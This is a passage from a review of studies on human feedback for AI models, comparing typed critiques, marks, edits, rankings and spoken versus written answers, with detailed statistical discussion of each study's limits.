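Replacing and free text did not differ significantly over the whole session. The added time therefore seems to come mainly from having to type words, and less from composing a sentence. For descriptions this short, the two methods may also require much the same information. In *Teaching Machines to Describe Images via Natural Language Feedback* (2017), annotators wrote a sentence about a mistake in an image caption, then highlighted the mistake and corrected it. Most of their sentences already contained both the wrong word and the right one.

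Free text had the highest quality scores overall, ahead of yes or no by *d* = 0.83, marking by 0.79 and replacing by 0.59. The scoring could explain part of the lead over yes or no, and the extra points for added detail could explain part of the lead over marking. Neither explains the lead over replacing as easily, because people who replaced words could also add details, though they probably had less reason to with a method built around single words.

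Marking and replacing did not score significantly higher than answering yes or no, even though the scoring favoured them. So people who only answered yes or no may have noticed faulty descriptions at least as often as the others. Their answers didn't show what was wrong, but they were much faster.

### What happened in the last quarter

Shahriari and colleagues divided the session into four blocks of 25 clips. Free text scored highest in the first three blocks but fell below marking and replacing in the last. Its drop from the first block to the last was very large (*d* = 2.03). People writing free text had been slightly slower than those replacing words, but in the last block they were faster.

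The researchers attribute this mainly to boredom and fatigue. Someone writing free text has to decide what to say and type whole sentences, so a tired person can save effort by writing less. Marking and replacing draw attention to particular words and require fewer decisions. The University of Florida's *Keeping humans in the loop* (2026), a news article about the study, gives the same explanation.

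That is plausible, but nobody measured how tired or bored the participants were. With the four groups combined, scores barely changed over the first three blocks and then fell sharply. If fatigue had built up steadily, some decline would be expected in the third block. People sped up mostly between the first and second blocks, with no loss of quality, which looks like practice.

The time limit could also explain the late drop. To finish 100 clips in 30 minutes, a participant had to average 18 seconds per clip, including viewing time. People who had to type were the most likely to fall behind, and they may have hurried at the end.

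Some participants probably never reached the last block. With 136 people and four blocks, there should be 544 average scores. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests, which depend on the number of scores included, suggest that about 30 were missing. If many of the missing scores belonged to people who wrote free text slowly and carefully, those left in the last block would have been faster and less careful from the start. The average would then fall even if nobody's work got worse. Comparing only the people who finished all 100 clips would test this.

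Shorter answers could also have lowered the score. Someone might write "Person carries paper towels up the stairs" early in the session and just "paper towels" later. Both report the error, but scorers would have to decide whether the second answer kept the rest of the description. Fewer added details would also mean fewer extra points. But that alone can't explain why free text scored below marking, because marking never earned extra points.

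### Other evidence on fatigue

Long stretches of repetitive checking don't always lead to worse work. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed millions of image descriptions, questions and checks by paid online workers, focusing on people who had completed at least 100 tasks. The descriptions were 97.9% accurate at the start and 96.6% accurate at the end. People who checked other workers' questions and answers agreed with the majority 88.1% of the time at the start and 89.0% at the end, and they became about 25% faster.

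The descriptions did become slightly more repetitive. The share of unique word pairs fell from 82.4% to 78.4%, and about 7% of the workers relied heavily on generic phrases that fitted almost any image. Typed feedback may similarly become plainer before it becomes less accurate, and plainer free text would lose extra points in the scheme Shahriari and colleagues used.

These workers could stop whenever they liked, so bored people could leave before their work suffered. They also spread the tasks over weeks or months, so their results are weak evidence about the last few minutes of a single timed session.

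Studies of simpler judgements have mixed results. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three annotators labelled the sentiment of texts in batches. Two of them increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, most of all in the batches where agreement between annotators fell fastest. But in *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared pairs of documents to tell which was written by a human, and their results did not clearly differ between the early, middle and late parts of a session.

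None of these studies compares typed critiques with simpler feedback under the same conditions, so the evidence that free text tires people faster than other methods is still weak. Even so, the drop in free text is a good reason to check quality late in a session, and perhaps to schedule breaks.

### False alarms

Shahriari and colleagues left descriptions without errors out of the main analysis because they wanted to study how people give feedback when something needs correcting. They reached the same conclusions when they repeated the analysis with those descriptions included. But they did not report how often each group called a correct description wrong, so the groups' false alarm rates can't be compared.

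This could matter a lot for the yes-or-no format. A participant could answer no to every faulty description and to 80% of the correct ones, still average 0.60 across the session, and get a perfect score in the main analysis.

A larger experiment suggests that people are more reluctant to report errors, real or not, if they have to type a correction. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to type the right one.

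People who had to type the figure made fewer corrections. They missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for factors such as age and attitudes to AI. If the same happened with the video descriptions, leaving out the correct descriptions would mean counting the errors people missed when they had to type but not the false alarms they avoided.

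Typing can have the opposite effect when there are many acceptable answers. In *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020), ten people, mostly translation students, checked English-to-German machine translations of talks. They corrected some sentences and marked the wrong words in others. They left 26% of sentences untouched when marking but only 0.3% when correcting, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked.

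Some of the additional changes were useful because marks can't show that a word is missing or that the order is wrong. Others rewrote translations that were already fine. People also sometimes fixed obvious problems but overlooked errors that changed the meaning elsewhere in the sentence. Counting words would therefore make correcting look much better at finding errors than it was.

Most video descriptions contain a few checkable facts, but someone writing free text can always add another detail. This puts them between emissions figures and translations. An emissions figure is either right or wrong, so typing a new one is extra work with no appeal beyond correcting an error, while a translation can nearly always be reworded.

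### Training models on the feedback

In a second experiment, Shahriari and colleagues trained two existing AI models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Video-LLaVA, to judge whether a description matched a clip. They used 80 of the clips for training, 10 for tuning and 10 for the final test. They also had a language model, Llama 3, rewrite the simpler kinds of feedback as full sentences, to see whether the rewritten feedback could replace free text.

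| Feedback used | LLaVA-NeXT-Video | Video-LLaVA | LLaVA-NeXT-Video, rewritten feedback | Video-LLaVA, rewritten feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 40% | – | – |
| Yes or no | 80% | 65% | 78% | 26% |
| Marking | 80% | 57% | 76% | 39% |
| Replacing | 84% | 68% | 85% | 82% |
| Free text | 90% | 75% | – | – |

Free text gave the best results of the four original kinds of feedback, followed by replacements. But replacements that Llama 3 had rewritten did better than free text on Video-LLaVA. Rewriting made yes-or-no answers and marks less useful, because they didn't include the right description and Llama 3 often made something up. For example, answering "no" to a description that mistakes paper towels for bags of books doesn't tell Llama 3 what the objects are.

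Each of the 10 test clips is worth 10 percentage points, so the lead of free text over the marking and yes-or-no methods on LLaVA-NeXT-Video is one clip. A model that got 9 clips right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%, and one that got 8 right could have anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Even a difference of 9 right against 4 would have a p-value of about 0.06.

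With only 10 clips, the accuracies that are not multiples of 10 must be averages over more than one answer per clip, perhaps from several participants' feedback or repeated runs. Averaging would make the figures steadier for these clips, but they would still be a poor guide to how the models would do on others. The agreement between the two models is also a poor guide, because both were tested on the same clips.

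The test also gave the models a lot of help, because each question included the human feedback along with the video and the description. In the yes-or-no version, the model saw the participant's verdict just before giving its own, so it could do well by copying. The accuracies partly measure how well a model uses a person's feedback on the same description, and they don't show how well it would catch errors alone.

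### Larger tests of training

A much larger project supports the idea that feedback is more useful for training when it includes the fix. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) had trained experts write critiques of AI-generated video captions. A model revised each caption using the critique, and the experts edited the critique until the revised caption was accurate. This produced about 20,000 sets, each containing an original caption, a critique and a revised caption. The researchers kept 5,000 of these sets for testing.

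To find out which parts of a critique matter, the researchers had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, add specific flaws to the experts' critiques. They then trained a model on each version and tested how often it rated the revised caption above the original, where guessing would give 50%.

| Critiques used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete and correct | 89.8% |
| Fix removed, such as "not wearing white" without the right colour | 67.2% |
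| A needed correction left out | 56.6% |
| A wrong correction put in | 47.1% |

Removing the fix makes a critique similar to marking, because the model learns what is wrong but not what is right. The loss of about 23 percentage points is much harder to attribute to chance than any difference on 10 clips. Wrong corrections did the most damage, so the smaller study's lack of data on false alarms matters more. However, a model produced the damaged critiques, and people asked only to mark errors might make different mistakes.

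In translation, marks worked about as well as corrections. Kreutzer and colleagues trained a translation model on roughly 1,040 sentences with each kind of feedback and tested it on 1,043 others. On a standard measure of similarity to human translations, the score rose from 23.9 to 24.6 with either kind. Bilingual judges rated 64% of the new translations at least as good as the old ones after training on marks, and 65% after training on corrections.

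Marking a sentence took about a fifth of the time it took to correct one, though part of this may be practice, because everyone corrected sentences before they marked any. Annotators also agreed much less about how much of a sentence to mark than about how much to correct. Perhaps marks were enough because a translation model often has a good alternative to a word marked as wrong, whereas a model that describes paper towels as books may not.

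### Why speech was left out

Shahriari and colleagues excluded voice, sketches and demonstrations because they thought these would change the task too much for a fair comparison. Their results therefore can't show whether speaking would have been faster than free text or held up better in the last quarter.

Speech might not save much time for feedback this short. The seven words "Person carries paper towels up the stairs" take about 8 seconds to type at the average desktop speed and 3 seconds to say at the phone dictation rate Ruan and colleagues measured. But speakers in Foley and colleagues' study took nearly 6 seconds longer than typists to start a sentence, which would cancel the saving.

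## Comments, marks and direct edits on AI-made interfaces

Unlike the video descriptions, which people could check against a clip, a screen design has no single right version, and two good designers may want different things from it. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2026) compared typed comments, marks and direct edits on AI-made screens, along with a choice between two screens. The team, most of them at Apple, wanted to know which kind of feedback would best train a model to design screens. The study shows how much feedback designers produce with each method, what they comment on, and how well a model can use that feedback. It has no detection rates, because the team didn't plant flaws or count how many the designers found.

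### Four ways of judging a screen

The 21 designers had between 2 and more than 30 years of experience. Each used all four methods in random order, for 10.5 minutes per method, after a short tutorial video.

Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a code-writing model, made the screens by writing 32 versions of a web page for each of about 200 descriptions. A scoring model from *UIClip* (2024) then picked the best 8 versions for each description. This removed many obvious failures, so the designers mostly saw plausible screens.

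When ranking, a designer chose the better of two screens made from the same description. When commenting, the designer typed a list of criticisms of one screen. When marking, which the researchers call sketching, the designer drew a box or placed a point on the screen and typed a comment about that place. When editing, the designer changed the screen directly in the design program Sketch.

| Method | Screens or pairs judged | Average time for each | Comments per screen | Characters per comment |
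|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 12 seconds | – | – |
| Typed comments | 152 | 87 seconds | 1.9 | 87 |
| Marks with comments | 181 | 73 seconds | 2.7 | 42 |
| Direct edits | 64 | 207 seconds | – | – |

The average times follow from the counts, because every designer spent the same time on each method.

### Short comments on details and longer ones on the whole design

By these averages, the designers made about 490 comments when marking and about 290 when typing lists. Marked comments could be shorter because a designer who has drawn a box around a heading can write "make this text larger" without saying which text they mean.

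Less typing explains only part of the difference in the number of comments. Leaving out 45 characters saves about 10 seconds at the average desktop typing speed, but the designers took about 19 seconds less per comment when marking (27 seconds instead of 46). The rest may come from what they commented on. Marked comments were typically about details, while typed lists more often had criticisms of the whole design, such as "the screen has poor information hierarchy". Such criticisms probably take more thought than noticing that some text is too small.

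This fits Patchan and colleagues' suspicion that margin notes would deal less with an essay's larger argument. But Wu and colleagues noticed the pattern while reading the comments and did not count how many there were of each kind. Nobody checked whether the comments were right. The extra 200 could be real flaws that the typed lists left out, or small complaints that a designer would not have bothered to describe in words.

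People who mark an interface can critique groups of elements as well as single ones. In *UICrit* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), seven designers typed critiques of screens from real Android apps and drew a box for each critique. They boxed single elements about as often as groups, and critiques of layout were more likely than others to cover a group.

The instructions may have helped. The designers were asked to explain in each critique what good design would look like, how the screen fell short, and how to fix it, and they had three sets of design guidelines to consult. Seven people worked full-time for about two weeks on 983 screens, or roughly half an hour per screen, though they also rated the designs and checked comments from an AI model. They came up with about 2.9 critiques of their own per screen, hardly more than the 2.7 that designers in the newer study made in just over a minute.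 The comparison is loose because the screens were different, but the extra time may have gone into writing fuller critiques rather than more of them.

### Turning feedback into preference pairs

Only ranking directly provides a preference pair. For the other methods, the researchers had to obtain a second screen.

| Feedback | Screen labelled better | Screen labelled worse | Who or what made the better screen |
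|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | the designer's choice | the other screen | the code model, before any feedback |
| Typed comments | a revised version | the original | the code model, following the comments |
| Marks with comments | a revised version | the original | the code model, following the comments and their places |
| Direct edits | the edited version | the original | the designer |

Wu and colleagues give the example of a checkout page that makes the total cost hard to find. A designer can describe this problem in a comment, whereas ranking only lets them prefer a different page, which might have the same problem. After the designer comments, Qwen2.5-Coder receives the page's code and the comments, with an instruction to incorporate the feedback, and its new code is rendered as a new screenshot.

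A mark shows where on the page the comment applies. The software finds the element that best matches the designer's box by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. It then gives the model that element's code along with the comment. A designer who is editing can enlarge the total shown on the page directly, without these steps.

The model worked from the page's code, without an image of it. The procedure automatically labeled the revised screen "better" without having the designer check it, even if the model had misinterpreted the comment or damaged the layout. Cen and colleagues avoided this problem by having their experts check the revised captions.

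Edits avoid the problem but don't record the designer's reasons. If the designer changed five things, the before-and-after pair doesn't show which changes mattered, or which were repairs and which were matters of taste.

### Agreement with other judges

Six members of the research team, all specialists in how people use computers, then chose the screen they thought was better designed from each pair in a sample. They didn't know what kind of feedback had produced the pair. They made 695 choices, and agreement is the share of those choices that matched the label.

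| Feedback | Agreement | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 49.2% | 42% to 57% |
| Typed comments | 57.3% | 50% to 65% |
| Marks with comments | 63.6% | 56% to 71% |
| Direct edits | 76.1% | 70% to 82% |

The intervals assume that every choice was independent and that the judges divided their choices about evenly among the four kinds of feedback, which fits the overall agreement of 61.7%. Under these assumptions, marks' lead over typed comments could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.23), and the result for typed comments is barely distinguishable from a coin flip.

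The advantage of edits over marks is clearer (p ≈ 0.01). But there were only 64 edited screens, so the judges would have seen many more than once. If repeated judgements of the same edited screen added no information, the p-value would rise to about 0.05.

### What the agreement figures measure

Wu and colleagues treat agreement as a proxy for data quality, which is reasonable for training. The judges preferred the original screen in 43% of their choices on typed-comment pairs, so by their standards the label was wrong in those cases.

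Agreement is a much weaker measure of the critiques themselves, because with comments and marks it depends on the model's skill as well as the designer's judgement. A designer may be right that a page has poor information hierarchy, but the model may not be able to improve it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this and expect stronger models to make better use of typed comments. Marks show where to make a change and tend to involve simpler changes, so they could lead to better screens even if the typed comments were better critiques.

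Judges could have assessed the critiques separately by checking whether each comment was right about the original screen. Or a designer could have implemented both kinds of comments instead of the model.

In an edited pair, a professional had spent three and a half minutes trying to make one screen better than the other, whereas the two screens in a ranked pair could be equally good. The high agreement on edits may therefore show mainly that designers can improve a mediocre screen. That is useful for training, but it doesn't mean the designers noticed more flaws while editing.

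The designers and the judges also answered slightly different questions about ranked pairs. If both screens were poor, designers were told to choose the better starting point for fixing, while judges chose the better design. A plain screen can be easy to fix and still look worse than an ambitious one with several mistakes.

49.2% is low even for a question of taste. In *DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025), 20 professional designers compared the same 600 pairs of AI-generated mobile screens, and two designers agreed on an average of 62.4% of the pairs. Agreement was highest for forms, at 72%, and only about 54% to 57% for screens such as logins and camera interfaces. Some of the gap is probably due to the filtering of the Apple team's screens, which removed pairs in which one screen was obviously bad.

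The six judges were members of the research team, but this is less of a concern because they didn't know which method had produced each pair. They may still share preferences that other designers don't, so outside judges could rank the methods differently.

### Do fixed rules cause the disagreement?

Wu and colleagues at Apple report that designers in earlier studies typed critiques using a fixed set of criteria. Designers then disagreed with many of the critiques that models produced from this data, and even with those of other designers. The team partly blame the rigid criteria, which they suspect are poorly suited to something as subjective as design. They also suspect that rating tasks reduce expert judgement to coarse labels.

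The citation given for the typed critiques is Duan, Li and colleagues (2024), *Generating Automatic Feedback on UI Mockups with Large Language Models*, which describes a tool that uses a language model to check designs against guidelines. The description of the critiques fits UICrit better. But Duan and colleagues assigned only one designer to each screen in UICrit, so its critiques can't be used to measure how often designers would have agreed. The closest evidence is that three people who judged whether AI-written comments were valid had low agreement, with a kappa of about 0.3.

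Rubrics don't seem to be the main cause of disagreement. Wu and colleagues' ranking task had no rubric and produced the lowest agreement of the four methods. The designers in DesignPref also had no rubric, and their Krippendorff's alpha, which has a similar scale to kappa, was 0.25. In *AUV-Bench* (2026), professional designers rated screens from 1 to 5 on eight fixed criteria, and alpha ranged from 0.33 for colour to 0.43 for layout. The screens and scales differ too much to conclude that rubrics help, but there is no sign here that rubrics reduce agreement.

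Differences in taste explain more of the disagreement. Peng and colleagues asked 13 of their designers to explain their choices on 106 pairs that had split the group almost evenly. Some preferred calm screens with a few options, while others wanted more information in one view. Some found light colours trustworthy, and others thought dark ones looked more premium. These designers often saw the same features but valued them differently, so a disagreement doesn't mean that one of them missed an error. *UIClip* reports an alpha of 0.37, based on only 10 shared pairs, and also attributes the disagreement to personal preference, including whether people were more familiar with Android or iPhone apps.

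Edits allow for such differences without requiring designers to resolve them. One designer might highlight the total on the checkout page in colour, while another moves it to a less crowded area. Both versions can be better than the original, so the two preference pairs don't conflict. If designers had to rank the two new versions, they might well disagree. This is Wu and colleagues' best argument against relying on rankings, and it applies with or without a rubric.

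### Which feedback trained the best model

The researchers used the pairs to train reward models, which give a screenshot a score for how well designed it is and how well it fits a description. Training adjusts the scores to reduce this penalty for each pair:

penalty = max(0, *s*(worse) − *s*(better) + *m*)

Here *s* is the score and *m* is a small margin, set at 0.01. There is no penalty when the better screen's score is higher by at least *m*.

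The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of feedback, starting from UIClip. About half the training pairs came from the designers, and UIClip labelled the rest. Qwen2.5-Coder then wrote 32 pages for each of about 11,600 new descriptions, and the reward model scored them. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder to favour the top-scoring page over a random one, so the designers' feedback influenced the final model only through these scores.

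Six members of the research team compared pages from the four resulting models, the original model, and a model trained with UIClip alone, again without knowing which model had made which page. The model trained on marks came first and the one trained on edits second, both ahead of the original. Training on typed comments or rankings led to no improvement or a slight decline. The model trained on rankings came last, although it had by far the most data. Training with UIClip alone had improved the original model, so the rankings seem to have cancelled out that benefit.

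These results are uncertain because the judges made only 405 comparisons. They compared each pair of models about 27 times, and one model would have had to win 20 of those for the difference to be significant on those comparisons alone. Each model was in about 135 comparisons in total, so its win rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, or about 60 points on the Elo scale the researchers used. On that scale, ratings centre on 1,000 and a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning. The researchers also trained only one model for each kind of feedback, so chance differences in training could have affected the results.

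Wu and colleagues think marks beat edits because there were almost three times as many marks, which made up for their lower agreement. The type of image may also have contributed. The marked pairs were browser screenshots, like the images the reward models later had to score, while the edited pairs were pictures from Sketch.

Typed comments and marks can be compared more directly, because the designers produced similar numbers of each and the same model used both to revise the screens. The better result for marks suggests that it helps to show a model where the problem is, though the requests made with marks were also simpler, which could explain the result too. Having the model revise the screens again from the marked comments without their locations would show how much of the advantage came from the locations.

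The reward model trained on 181 marked screens also improved two other code models. Judges preferred the better one to GPT-5, a leading model in 2025. The researchers didn't repeat this test with edits or typed comments, so edits might have worked just as well.

### Written critiques and recordings of people using websites

A later study involving Jason Wu used the same model to carry out all the critiques and varied only their source. Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Revision-Based Learning from Interactive Experience and Feedback*, had 24 people each try one task on each of 15 AI-generated websites while software recorded their screens. Participants then watched the recordings and typed critiques. An AI model listed usability problems from the same recordings, an AI agent tried similar tasks and reported on them, and another agent only read the websites' code.

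Gemini 3.8 Flash then repaired the websites, using critiques from one source at a time. The researchers turned the repairs into training examples for Inkling and Qwen, the two models that had made the websites. They measured the share of tasks that an AI agent could complete, first on the repaired websites and then on new websites made by the trained models.

| Source of critiques | Critiques | Repaired websites, Inkling / Qwen | New websites, Inkling / Qwen |
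|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 81% / 94% | 79% / 84% |
| Written by users | 341 | 83% / 93% | 76% / 86% |
| AI model watching users' recordings | 585 | 85% / 94% | 85% / 91% |
| AI agent trying tasks | 544 | 86% / 95% | 83% / 90% |
| AI agent reading code | 2,979 | 86% / 97% | 72% / 83% |

The agent that read the code made by far the most critiques, and these led to the best repairs, but the models trained on them made the worst new websites. People comparing the new websites also rated these models lowest, with Elo scores of 974 for Inkling and 982 for Qwen, compared with 1,023 and 1,014 for the models trained on critiques from recordings. The confidence intervals overlap and the new websites covered only 14 designs, so the ranking could change in a larger test. A long list of critiques that helps repair one website may still be poor training data for building others.

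The users' written critiques did less well than those the AI model drew from recordings of the same sessions. Perhaps users got past some difficulties without thinking them worth typing, or didn't recognise their own confusion as a fault in the website. However, Li and colleagues counted each written comment once, even if it covered several problems, while they counted the AI model's problems separately. They also didn't check how many of the AI model's 585 problems were real. The users could have helped by confirming which of these problems they had run into.

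## Listening to AI answers and reading them

Voice assistant users hear answers instead of reading them, and some developers have evaluators listen too. A listener can't skim an answer and has to remember or replay a sentence to compare it with a later one.

### The same answers as text and as speech

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested whether people prefer the same answers when they hear them as when they read them. The study used 100 requests from PRISM, a collection of typed conversations between people and AI models, and two competing answers to each. A speech program read the answers aloud in a neutral voice.

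The researchers randomly assigned people to listen or read. Both groups read the earlier conversation as text, then got the two answers one after the other. Listeners had to play each recording to the end once and could then replay it, while readers could reread. Everyone rated each answer from 1 to 100 on a slider that showed no numbers, then chose a winner or declared a tie, and could type a reason.

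Of the 106 people recruited, 12 failed an attention check, which left 46 listeners and 48 readers. Each person judged 20 pairs, so each answer got about nine ratings in each medium.

| | Listening | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per pair | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |
| Average rating gap when choosing a winner | 27.9 points | 41.7 points |
| Reliability of one person's rating | 0.31 | 0.24 |
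| Reliability of the average rating | 0.81 | 0.74 |

The experiment measured preference, not errors found. Nobody listed the errors in the answers, so it has no detection rates.

### How consistent the ratings were

The reliability figures are intraclass correlations, which measure the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the answers, rather than from chance or from some raters being more generous than others. The correlation would be 1 if all raters agreed on each answer's rating, and 0 if the ratings depended only on the rater and chance.

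Averaging raises it, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rating has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* ratings has:

reliability = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

A single reader's rating has a reliability of 0.24. Averaging three readers' ratings gives 3 × 0.24 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.24), or about 0.49, and averaging nine gives 0.74. By a common convention, values under 0.5 are poor and values above 0.75 are good. One evaluator's rating is therefore a poor guide to what a group would think, whether the evaluators listen or read.

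Listeners were at least as consistent with each other as readers were. Elsewhere in the paper, the averages have slightly higher reliabilities, 0.82 for listeners and 0.79 for readers, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.11). But listening took much longer. In the time nine people needed to listen to the answers, about 15 could have read them, which would give a reliability of about 0.83 by the formula.

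Consistent ratings can still be wrong. If all nine evaluators miss a false date, the miss does nothing to lower their reliability.

### Did listening change the preferred answer?

For each of 100 requests, Broukhim and colleagues checked whether listeners and readers gave the same answer the higher average rating. The two groups agreed on 53 requests, which was not significantly different from the 50 expected by chance.

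It would be a mistake to conclude that listening reversed the other 47 preferences. Two groups of readers would also disagree sometimes, especially when both answers are about equally good. How often they would disagree is hard to pin down. If the reliability of 0.74 applied to the gap between two answers, and the gaps followed a bell curve, two groups of nine readers would agree on about 76% of requests:

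agreement = ½ + arcsin(0.74) ÷ π ≈ 0.76

That may be too high, because the coefficient covers all 200 answers at once. Some of the consistency it measures could come from both answers being good for some requests and poor for others, which doesn't help anyone choose between two answers to the same request.

For a more direct comparison, the researchers split the readers into two halves on 30 of the requests. The halves agreed only 54% of the time (interval 43% to 67%). On this evidence, listeners and readers disagreed no more than readers did with each other. But each half had only four or five people per answer, and readers were unusually inconsistent on these 30 requests (average rating reliability 0.45). A second full group of readers for all 100 requests would have given a much better baseline.

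Their prompt-by-prompt analysis is stronger evidence that the medium mattered. They used the individual ratings to test whether the gap between two answers' ratings changed with the medium by more than the variation between raters would explain. On average, the medium did not significantly shift ratings towards either answer (p = 0.46), as expected, since the answers had no consistent order. But its effect differed significantly between prompts (p < 0.001), with a standard deviation of about 13 points.

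Chance probably caused about as much of the disagreement. With only nine raters per medium, the two groups' gaps would differ by about 13 or 14 points even if the medium had no effect, judging by the variation in ratings that the researchers published for 30 requests. So the experiment shows that listening changes some preferences, but fewer than 53%.

Whether a request depends on earlier conversation may also matter. The groups preferred different answers on 68% of the 40 requests that made sense only in light of the previous turn, compared with 35% of the requests that stood alone. Two groups choosing at random would disagree about half the time, so the 68% is hard to explain by noise alone (p ≈ 0.04), although it is only one of several patterns the researchers looked at.

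### Length, order and rating gaps

Longer answers got higher ratings from both readers and listeners, but the effect was about 40% larger for readers. This difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). Readers can see at a glance that an answer is long and may take its length as a sign of thoroughness, whereas listeners have to spend more time hearing it.

Cho, Jedema and colleagues (2024), in *Speechworthy Instruction-tuned Language Models*, had people read or hear GPT-4's answers to 80 requests and rate them from 0 to 2. The average rating for length fell from 1.70 in text to 1.44 in audio, mostly because listeners found the answers too long. Listeners also found them slightly harder to understand and more often thought they contained too much information.

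Ratings for correctness did not differ significantly between text (1.97) and audio (1.99). Nearly every answer got the top score, so the similar ratings are weak evidence that people notice errors equally well in both media. The answers may have contained few errors for either group to miss. Cho and colleagues then collected more than 20,000 preference pairs from people who only heard the answers, and used them to train models to give answers better suited to speech.

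Both groups in the newer study rated the second answer more favourably (p = 0.012), with no significant difference between listening and reading. Evaluators who read usually see both answers side by side, which avoids this problem, but recordings have to be played one after the other. Munz, in *When a Voice Guides Our Choice*, compares hearing options to hearing a waiter recite the specials, when the first dish is fading from memory by the end. Listeners could replay the first answer after hearing the second, but did so in only 23% of trials.

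Listeners also chose winners by smaller differences in ratings than readers did. They may have been more sensitive to small differences between answers, or they may just have used less of the scale. Listeners and readers still differed after the researchers adjusted for how widely each person spread their ratings, at least on the requests in the follow-up tests.

The neutral voice may partly explain the difference between listeners and readers. In a follow-up with 30 of the requests, the most expressive of three other voices closed about 61% of that difference. But that voice also spoke faster, and its advantage over the original voice was not quite significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The other two voices had little effect.

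If developers who turn ratings into preference pairs treat ratings less than, say, 30 points apart as a tie, they will throw away many choices that listeners were willing to make.

### The reasons evaluators gave

The participants wrote 658 reasons for their choices. Listeners more often used the words "user" and "help", while readers more often used "detail" and "response". Broukhim and colleagues suggest that listeners thought more about whether an answer served the person asking, and readers more about its content, but word counts are only a rough sign of this.

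The three requests with the largest differences between the groups are more revealing.

| Request and answer | Readers' rating | Listeners' rating |
|---|---|---|
| **An interesting fact about fish** | | |
| Gives three facts | 82.2 | 58.2 |
| Gives one fact | 47.8 | 90.7 |
| **A six-month wrestling storyline** | | |
| Complete storyline | 72.9 | 72.6 |
| Richer storyline, but breaks off and crowns the champion after three months | 44.9 | 90.1 |
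| **Something lighter to watch** | | |
| Recommendation only | 66.4 | 75.2 |
| Recommendation followed by invented dialogue | 68.4 | 33.7 |

In the fish example, a reader complained that one answer "only gave one" fact. A listener thought the other answer "went off course by providing 3 facts", because the request was for one. They noticed the same difference but disagreed about which answer it made worse.

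The wrestling storyline is closer to a missed error. The request was for a six-month storyline, and readers could check the length by glancing down the page. Listeners would have had to keep track of the months through more than a minute of narration. One listener mentioned glitches in the sound but still thought the answer told a much better story.

The invented dialogue had the opposite effect. Readers could skip it, and some dismissed it as "extra junk", but listeners had to hear it all. One listener wrote that the answer "just went off the rails". So listening may hide some faults and make others more obvious.

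The researchers picked these examples because they were extreme, and each average comes from about nine people. The researchers hypothesize that reading suits content people can check and listening suits content they experience, such as stories. The type of request did not significantly predict how much it mattered whether people read or listened.

### Confident wording

Readers can also overlook errors because of how an answer is written. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), hidden instructions made AI models answer either cautiously or assertively. Crowd workers, who were told to check facts with Google or Wikipedia, marked whether the answers contained factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

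| Style of answer | Marked as factually wrong by crowd workers | Marked as factually wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about style | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. If the researchers' sample was typical, the workers can't have caught more than about 9% of the assertive answers with factual errors, even if every error they reported was real. For cautious answers, the limit is about 57%.

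The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their rates are imprecise. Part of the gap may also come from combining the workers' verdicts. Hosking and colleagues say they took the most common verdict among four workers, so an error that only one caught would not count. Wang and colleagues' filter similarly removes lone dissenters from HelpSteer3.

The models in this experiment, such as Llama 2, are long out of date, so their error rates don't indicate those of current models. The workers' trust in confident wording is still a concern, because current models can also give wrong answers in confident wording.

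### Planted errors in spoken and written answers

There is direct evidence that people are worse at noticing errors when they listen than when they read. In *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (2024), Anderl, Klein and colleagues ran two experiments in which a total of 1,222 people rated the credibility of short texts on general knowledge. Half the texts were accurate. The others contained several deliberate errors, including false facts and statements that contradicted each other.

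One group heard the text from a voice assistant, another watched a chatbot type out the same words, and a third read them as a finished encyclopedia entry. If people could tell accurate texts from inaccurate ones, they would rate the accurate ones as much more credible.

| Comparison of how well people told the texts apart | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finished text and voice | finished text better (p < 0.001) | finished text better (p = 0.008) |
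| Typed-out text and voice | typed-out text better (p = 0.02) | no significant difference (p = 0.67) |
| Finished text and typed-out text | no significant difference (p = 0.21) | finished text better (p = 0.03) |

In both experiments, participants judged credibility better when they read finished text than when they listened to the voice assistant. The source probably doesn't explain this, because removing the names Wikipedia, ChatGPT and Alexa in part of the second experiment made no significant difference. However, the effects were small, and participants rated credibility without pointing out any errors, so they may have found a text slightly suspicious without being able to say what was wrong with it.

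Utz, one of the researchers, says people might trust a voice assistant too much because they assume that what they hear is true, as they would in conversation, and because they can't reread it to look for inconsistencies. Typed-out text seems to have lost part of the advantage of finished text even though people could still read it, which gives some support to the first reason. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* similarly reports that people found false health texts more credible when presented as a chatbot conversation than as an online article.

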